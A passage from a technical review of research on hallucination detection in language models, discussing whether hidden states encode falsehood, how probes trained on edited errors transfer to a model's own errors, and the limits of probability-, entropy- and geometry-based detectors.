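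In a further experiment, GPT-4o supplied wrong answers to 1,929 of the questions, which the prompt attributed to a candidate. This setup is closer to imposing a false continuation. Gemma accepted 31% of the plausible wrong answers, 11% of the on-topic but clearly wrong ones, and 2% of the unrelated ones. For the capital of Australia, "Sydney" would be a plausible wrong answer and "scarf" an unrelated one. Differences in likelihood alone could produce this order, since plausible answers are usually also more probable. Kumaran and colleagues did not control for the probability Gemma gave to each supplied answer, so their evidence for a signal separate from likelihood comes from Gemma's own answers.

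### Where a separate signal has support

The evidence that hidden states encode falsehood is strongest for short factual statements, because Marks and Tegmark tested these on data where truth and likelihood were negatively correlated. But they deliberately chose uncontroversial statements, so their experiments cannot distinguish truth from common belief. A probe that tracked common belief would classify such statements correctly but fail on popular misconceptions. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) also argues that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, so probes may not be detecting truthfulness.

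In arithmetic, hidden states often contain information about the correct sum, but the small models that Bertolazzi and colleagues studied mostly failed to compare it with a wrong sum in the text. For trivia, Gemma's assessment of its own answers is at least partly separate from their output probability, but it misses most of the errors. The evidence is weaker still for advice and contested claims. For instance, Marín's questions about bonds and medicines have no good answers as unlikely as the bad ones to serve as a control.

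These experiments also don't test a single false word forced into an answer the model is writing. An experimenter could test this with the four sentences about Paris by letting the model begin a sentence about where Paris is, forcing "in" or "not in", then forcing "France" or "Japan", and reading the hidden state at the full stop. Each country would complete one true sentence and one false one, so neither the country's name nor its association with Paris could show whether the sentence was true.

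## What this means for detecting hallucinations

When experimenters force a model to produce a false token, they usually pick one to which the model gave a low probability, which makes it stand out. A hallucination detector has to catch false tokens that the model chose itself, usually because it gave them a high probability, so there may be no conflict for the model to register.

In the Australian example, suppose a second model has learned its geography badly and gives "Sydney" 0.85, "Canberra" 0.10 and "inland" 0.05. (These figures are invented too.) Both models end up with the same false sentence:

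| | "Sydney" forced on the first model | "Sydney" chosen by the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Sydney" | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Surprisal in nats | 3.00 | 0.16 |
| Entropy of the forecast in nats | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Excess surprise in nats | 2.6 | −0.36 |

A signal that tracks surprise would respond to the forced word but not to the word the second model chose, because the chosen word is less surprising than the average token drawn from that model's forecast. A signal that tracks falsehood could still help, but only if the second model had stored the right capital in a form that its forecast did not reflect.

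The two cases overlap when the first model happens to draw "Sydney" by random sampling, so findings about forced words apply directly there. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026) randomly sampled 20 completions of each prompt from Qwen2.5-1.5B. For the capital of Kazakhstan, the model was right 13 times and wrong 4 times. For Myanmar, it was right 3 times and wrong 17 times, typically naming Yangon, the largest city, instead of Naypyidaw. Forced decoding imitates the occasional error about Kazakhstan fairly well, but it is a poor imitation of the model's usual answer about Myanmar.

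### From edited errors to a model's own

*Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct test of whether detectors carry over from errors supplied to a model to errors it makes itself. The team had LLaMA-2 13B summarise news articles, continue conversations using a given fact, and describe restaurants from a list of attributes. Annotators marked every passage in its output that the source did not support. The team also used errors created by editing. For summarisation, these came from an existing collection of human-written summaries with errors inserted by hand. For the other two tasks, the team kept the human-written response and changed the source. In one example, a reply calling Elvis one of the most famous musicians of his century now followed a statement that he was among the least known.

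They then ran this text through LLaMA by forced decoding and trained probes on the hidden states. The table gives F1 scores for detecting LLaMA's own errors. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged responses that contain an error) and recall (the share of responses with errors that the detector flags). The "coin" flags responses at random, at the rate that gives the best F1.

| Task | Probe trained on LLaMA's own errors | Probe trained on edited errors | Average log probability | Coin |
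|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Conversation | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Restaurants | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Probes trained on edited errors did much worse than probes trained on errors LLaMA made itself, and on the restaurant data they did no better than chance. Their scores were also within 0.02 of those from a detector that used only the average log probability of the response. Similar scores don't prove that the two detectors use the same information, but what the probes learned from edited errors was no more useful for detection than likelihood.

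Transfer in the opposite direction was less consistent. Probes trained on LLaMA's own errors scored 0.90 and 0.94 on the edited conversations and restaurant descriptions, but only 0.17 on the edited summaries. Half of the edited examples contained errors, so flagging every one would have scored 0.67.

The two training sets differ in more than the kind of error. People wrote the correct responses in the edited set, so a probe trained on it had no examples of LLaMA's own prose, and some of its failures may come from the unfamiliar style. The set of edited summaries was also smaller. These tasks should be easier than recalling a capital city, because the source is in the prompt and LLaMA can compare even a word it assigns high probability with that source. CH-Wang and colleagues count any unsupported statement as a hallucination, even a true one.

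*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026), a newer comparison of 22 detection methods, also found a large drop. It scored the methods by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the same ranking score that Kumaran and colleagues used for Gemma's verdicts, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. One of its probes, which reads how the hidden state changes between four upper layers of Llama-3.3-70B, scored 0.96 on HaluEval, a benchmark with ready-made right and wrong answers. It scored 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers.

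They attribute the drop to wording, because a comparison of the answer texts that used no model reached 0.98 on the ready-made answers. But the formula printed for this comparison gives each pair of answers a single score, so it is unclear how it could tell the right answer from the wrong one. The drop from 0.96 to 0.62 doesn't depend on that explanation.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu's results on two other benchmarks, RAGTruth and HaluBench, are weaker evidence about a model's own errors. They describe both as freely generated, but RAGTruth is a 2024 collection of answers that experts had already labelled, so the models under test were most likely reading text that other models had written. On RAGTruth, nearly every method was close to chance. They give the range as 0.43 to 0.57, although their results include one method at 0.78 and another at 0.39. On HaluBench, their probe and a classifier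 like Azaria and Mitchell's both reached 0.91, but the comparison of wording alone reached 0.77.

### Errors that draw on real knowledge

Some of a model's own errors are much easier to detect than others. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues separate errors that draw on what the model has learned about the subject from errors that do not. If a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", it is using a strong association between the two names. If it completes the same sentence about the obscure Brenda Johnston with "Portland", it has probably just named a plausible city.

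To sort the errors, they blocked attention from the subject's name and measured how much the model's prediction changed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. They called an error associated if the prediction changed more than it did on average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. LLaMA-3-8B answered 3,506 of 12,293 questions correctly. It made 1,406 associated errors (16% of all errors) and 7,381 unassociated ones. For the most popular subjects, judged by Wikipedia page views, about 29% of errors were associated.

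Associated errors and correct answers come from the same steps. Early layers add facts about the subject to the hidden states at its name, attention in the middle layers carries this information to the end of the prompt, and the upper layers turn it into an answer. Because the information differs between subjects, it pushes the states at the end of the prompt apart. By layer 25, the average cosine similarity between these states had fallen to about 0.2, both among correct answers and among associated errors. For unassociated errors, less of this information reached the end of the prompt, and the states stayed more similar, at about 0.5. A classifier can therefore pick out unassociated errors as a cluster, but associated errors are mixed in with the correct answers.

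The table gives AUROC for separating each kind of error from correct answers, with detectors trained for that kind:

| What the detector uses | LLaMA, associated | LLaMA, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Hidden state at the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
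| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Page views, which come from outside the model, detect LLaMA's unassociated errors nearly as well as its hidden states do. Much of what these detectors pick up could therefore be the obscurity of the person in the question. Their score of 0.69 on associated errors is clearly above chance but far too low to rely on.

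Cheang and colleagues also trained LLaMA to refuse one kind of error while keeping its correct answers. After training on unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new unassociated errors but only 28% of associated ones. That was about the same as the share of correct answers it wrongly refused, 29.5%. After training on associated errors, it refused only 33% of new associated errors.

Part of the gap between the two kinds of error follows from how the researchers sorted them. Hiding the name can change a prediction greatly only if the prediction was concentrated on something specific to that name, so the sorting tends to put confident errors in the associated group. Detectors based on answer probability were therefore bound to struggle with that group. The overlap in hidden states is more informative, and a separate intervention supports it because corrupting the states at the subject or at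 the end of the prompt disrupted associated errors and correct answers in much the same way.

### Wrong answers with the right one in reach

Other studies found information about the right answer inside models that were giving a wrong one. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, looked for it in the model's next-token probabilities. A model set to write its most probable token can get an answer wrong because the probability of the right one is split between several ways of writing it. In their illustration, the right answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. It can start with "Saint" (probability 0.244), "St" (0.115) or "C" (0.131), for a total of 0.49. The model instead writes "Mos", the start of a wrong answer, because its probability of 0.312 is higher than that of any other single token.

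They added up the probability of every token that could begin an accepted form of the right answer:

P(right answer) = Σ p(v), summed over the first tokens v of its accepted forms

If this total was at least 0.2 but the answer was wrong, they called the error a commitment failure. In nine instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, 16 to 47% of hallucinations were commitment failures, and the share rose with model size within each family.

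The definition is broad, because in about 80% of these cases the model's answer shares only its first token with the right answer. Writing "Adam Levine" when the answer is Adam Smith counts as a commitment failure if "Adam" had a probability of 0.2, even if all of that probability was for Levine. The evidence that the model had the right answer available is stronger when its first token did not match any form of that answer. These cases made up 2.9 to 10.2% of hallucinations. Their number rose from 84 in the smallest Llama to 170 in the 70-billion-parameter one, while total errors fell from 2,559 to 1,659.

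Split spellings explain such failures mainly in small or pretrained models. In the largest instruction-tuned models, nearly all the probability of the right answer was on one token, but a wrong token had more. The average probability of that wrong token rose from 0.33 to 0.49 across the instruction-tuned Llama models but only from 0.26 to 0.33 across the pretrained ones. Yeom and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning makes larger models concentrate probability more sharply on one answer, whether right or wrong.

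*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) looked in the hidden states instead. Each prompt assigned a word such as "apple" to one key and then "banana" to a second key, with filler text after each. Qwen2.5-3B then had to give the first word, and it often gave the wrong one. On the trials it got wrong with 256 filler tokens in each gap, a linear probe on the final layer identified the right word 74% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing.

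A 2% chance of guessing correctly implies about 50 possible words, so identifying one takes ln 50, or 3.9 nats, of information. If all 50 are equally likely, a probe with 74% accuracy has extracted at least 2.3 nats, by Fano's inequality, which relates error rates to information. Qwen's output used almost none of this information. With 1,024 filler tokens, repeating the correct assignment near the question raised Qwen's score from 0 to 399 out of 400. But the correct word was in the prompt, where attention could copy it, so this is evidence about failing to use the context rather than failing to recall a stored fact.

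### Patching in both directions

Akarlar tested whether a wrong answer can be turned back into a right one. Qwen2.5-1.5B completed each of 61 prompts repeatedly, and for 27 of them it gave at least two right and two wrong completions. Since the prompt was identical each time, the model must have assigned some probability to both outcomes. Only four of the 27 were plain factual prompts such as the one about Myanmar. Thirteen contained a false premise, such as that the Amazon flows through Europe, and a completion counted as wrong if it accepted the premise.

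For eight of these prompts, Akarlar copied the hidden state at one layer from a correct run into an incorrect run at the first generated step, then let the model continue. Akarlar also did the reverse, copying from an incorrect run into a correct one. At the best layer for each direction, 33.3% of incorrect runs became correct and 87.5% of correct runs became incorrect. The averages over all 28 layers were 16.0% and 68.5%. Akarlar compares hallucination to a basin that a model falls into easily and has difficulty leaving.

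The comparison lacks a baseline for the second direction. When Qwen answered these prompts again without a patch, it was right only 10.4% of the time, and the other 89.6% of runs were wrong or impossible to classify. If about 70% were wrong, an average corruption rate of 68.5% would mean that the patches had no effect. Akarlar instead compares the corruption rate with the 10.4% of reruns that were right. A better control would be to patch correct runs with states from other correct runs and count how many go wrong.

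Each rate also comes from only 24 trials. Akarlar measured the same correction, at layer 20 and the first step, in three sweeps and got 12.5%, 20.8% and 29.2%. For corruption at that layer and step, one sweep gave 87.5% and another 58.3%. The repeated sampling is therefore better evidence than the patching. The sampling shows that a right answer can be available when the model gives a wrong one, but there is little reason yet to think errors are inherently more stable than correct answers.

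### How both sets of results can hold

A model can contain the right answer without containing any sign of which answer is right. Suppose a model makes these two forecasts, again with invented numbers:

| Question | Most probable answer | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia | Sydney, 0.60 | Canberra, 0.30 |
| Capital of New Zealand | Wellington, 0.60 | Auckland, 0.30 |

The first answer is a commitment failure by Yeom and colleagues' definition, because "Canberra" has a probability above 0.2. The second is correct. A researcher who knows the correct answer can call "Canberra" in the first case knowledge that the model failed to use. A detector without the correct answers cannot determine that the top answer is wrong in one case, because both cases have one highly probable answer and a less probable alternative.

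The studies that find the right answer all depend on an outside source that supplies it. Yeom and colleagues need a list of accepted answers to compute their total, and they say the total therefore cannot serve as a detector. Karim and colleagues train their probe to name the correct word, so their training data must include it. Cheang and colleagues ask the harder question of whether one classifier can recognise wrong answers across different subjects. Their associated errors might well include cases in which the right answer was the model's second choice.

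A model could still make the missing comparison itself by evaluating its answer after writing it. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B rejected about a third of its own wrong trivia answers, and that its output probability hardly predicted which ones. Cheang and colleagues traced the states up to the end of the prompt, before any answer existed, so their account of the shared geometry does not rule this out. Applying a detector one or two tokens after the answer, and testing it on associated errors, would show how much this evaluation adds.

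### What current detectors read

The detectors that need the least compute use the probability of the answer or the entropy of the next-token distribution. These miss confident errors, and entropy can also raise false alarms when a model splits its probability between two forms of the same word, such as "Saint" and "St". Semantic entropy avoids these false alarms by sampling several answers, grouping those with the same meaning and computing the entropy over the groups.

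Estimating semantic entropy takes several generations per question, however, and an error that the model repeats consistently can still be mistaken for knowledge. If the three words in the invented forecasts count as separate answers, semantic entropy is 0.39 nats for the model that favours "Canberra" and 0.52 for the one that favours "Sydney". All ten samples would be "Canberra" 35% of the time for the first model, and all ten would be "Sydney" 20% of the time for the second. Repeated sampling detects errors better when a model invents a different answer each time.

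Probes on hidden states do better on ordinary question-answering benchmarks. In *DRIFT*, Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) train a small network on one middle layer, using less than 0.1% of the computation needed to generate a token. (Hussain and Kantarcioglu's probe, also called DRIFT, is a different method.) For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the AUROC was 0.94 with the answer included and 0.87 from the question alone, compared with 0.78 for semantic entropy. Including the answer improved the score in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark. In the main comparison, Bhatnagar and colleagues chose the best layer for each combination, which gave their probe an advantage over semantic entropy. With the layer fixed and only the question as input, probes trained on one benchmark mostly scored between 0.72 and 0.88 on another. They therefore transferred between sets of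 questions much better than CH-Wang and colleagues' probes transferred from edited errors to errors LLaMA made itself.

The version that reads only the question estimates whether the model is likely to answer correctly. It cannot be responding to a false word, because the model has not written one yet. Akarlar found a similar signal at the end of the prompt, with a correlation of 0.78 between a probe's prediction and how often Qwen hallucinated. But among the 22 prompts about invented people and things, the correlation was −0.05, and it was not significant within the other kinds of prompt either. The probe seems to have learned which kinds of prompt tend to produce hallucinations, which is useful for deciding when to call a stronger model but not much help in judging a particular answer.

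A high average can also hide poor performance on associated errors. When the correct answers are the same, the AUROC for a mixture of errors is the average of the scores for each kind, weighted by how common it is. With the LLaMA figures above, and assuming a single detector that achieved both scores:

0.16 × 0.69 + 0.84 × 0.93 ≈ 0.89

That looks like a good detector, but it would do badly on errors about well-known subjects, which may be the subjects people are most likely to ask about. Bhatnagar and colleagues do not report these errors separately from others.

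Some detectors use the geometry of hidden states more directly. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) measures how close the state before the output layer is to a decision boundary, where two tokens would score equally. Hallucinated answers tend to be closer. For an ordinary output layer, the distance to the boundary between tokens a and b is

d = (z_a − z_b) / |w_a − w_b|

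where z is a token's logit and w its row in the unembedding matrix. The numerator is just ln(p_a / p_b), so this distance is largely another measure of confidence, and a confident error will be far from the boundary. Cherukuri and Varshney develop the idea of attractor-like regions in *Hallucination Basins* (2026) and report that pushing the states of factual answers towards such a region makes hallucination more likely. As with steering along a surprise direction, this shows that the states can cause errors, but a detector also needs them to differ reliably between confident errors and correct answers.

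Geometric measures can respond to faults other than falsehood. According to *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026), two of three such measures in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responded to incomplete answers and the third to incoherent ones. The measures' typical values also differed between mathematics, history and counting, so a single threshold is unreliable.

Attention is most useful when the evidence is in the input. For models that describe images, *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) uses the change in attention from each layer to the next to detect described objects that are not in the picture. The full sequence of changes gives an AUROC of 0.88, while the largest change alone gives 0.73, so the signal is spread over many layers. When a model is asked for the capital of Australia, the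 input doesn't contain the evidence, so attention mainly shows whether the model drew on the subject, which the model also does when it makes associated errors.

### Reading the answer with a second model

When a model reads text that another model wrote, it processes words it did not choose, just as it does when forced to produce a continuation. CH-Wang and colleagues ran LLaMA-2 13B's responses through the 7- and 70-billion-parameter versions and found no significant difference in how well probes detected the errors. The signal therefore does not have to come from the model that made the mistake, and a second model that predicted a different word could register a conflict that the first did not.

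Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, tested this on the harder task of finding the token where a hallucination begins. They trained classifiers on the hidden states of SmolLM2 (1.7 billion parameters) as it read answers written by Mistral 7B, and compared them with classifiers trained on Mistral's own states. They scored both by the area under the precision-recall curve, which would be 0.005 for random guessing because these tokens are rare. The best classifier scored 0.242 on SmolLM2's states and 0.221 on Mistral's. But two of the five classifier designs did better on Mistral's states, and the test contained only 57 of these tokens, so the result is stronger evidence that the two models' states work equally well than that SmolLM2's work better.

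Gupta and Buscaldi leave open why a smaller model does as well. It may be because its forecasts differ, but a probe could also learn which kinds of phrase tend to begin an unsupported claim, regardless of their source. Comparing the two models' surprisal at the 57 tokens would help separate these explanations. If the difference in forecasts is the reason, the method will fail on misconceptions that both models have learned. For example, a second model that also gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.85 would assign it the same surprisal of 0.16 nats.
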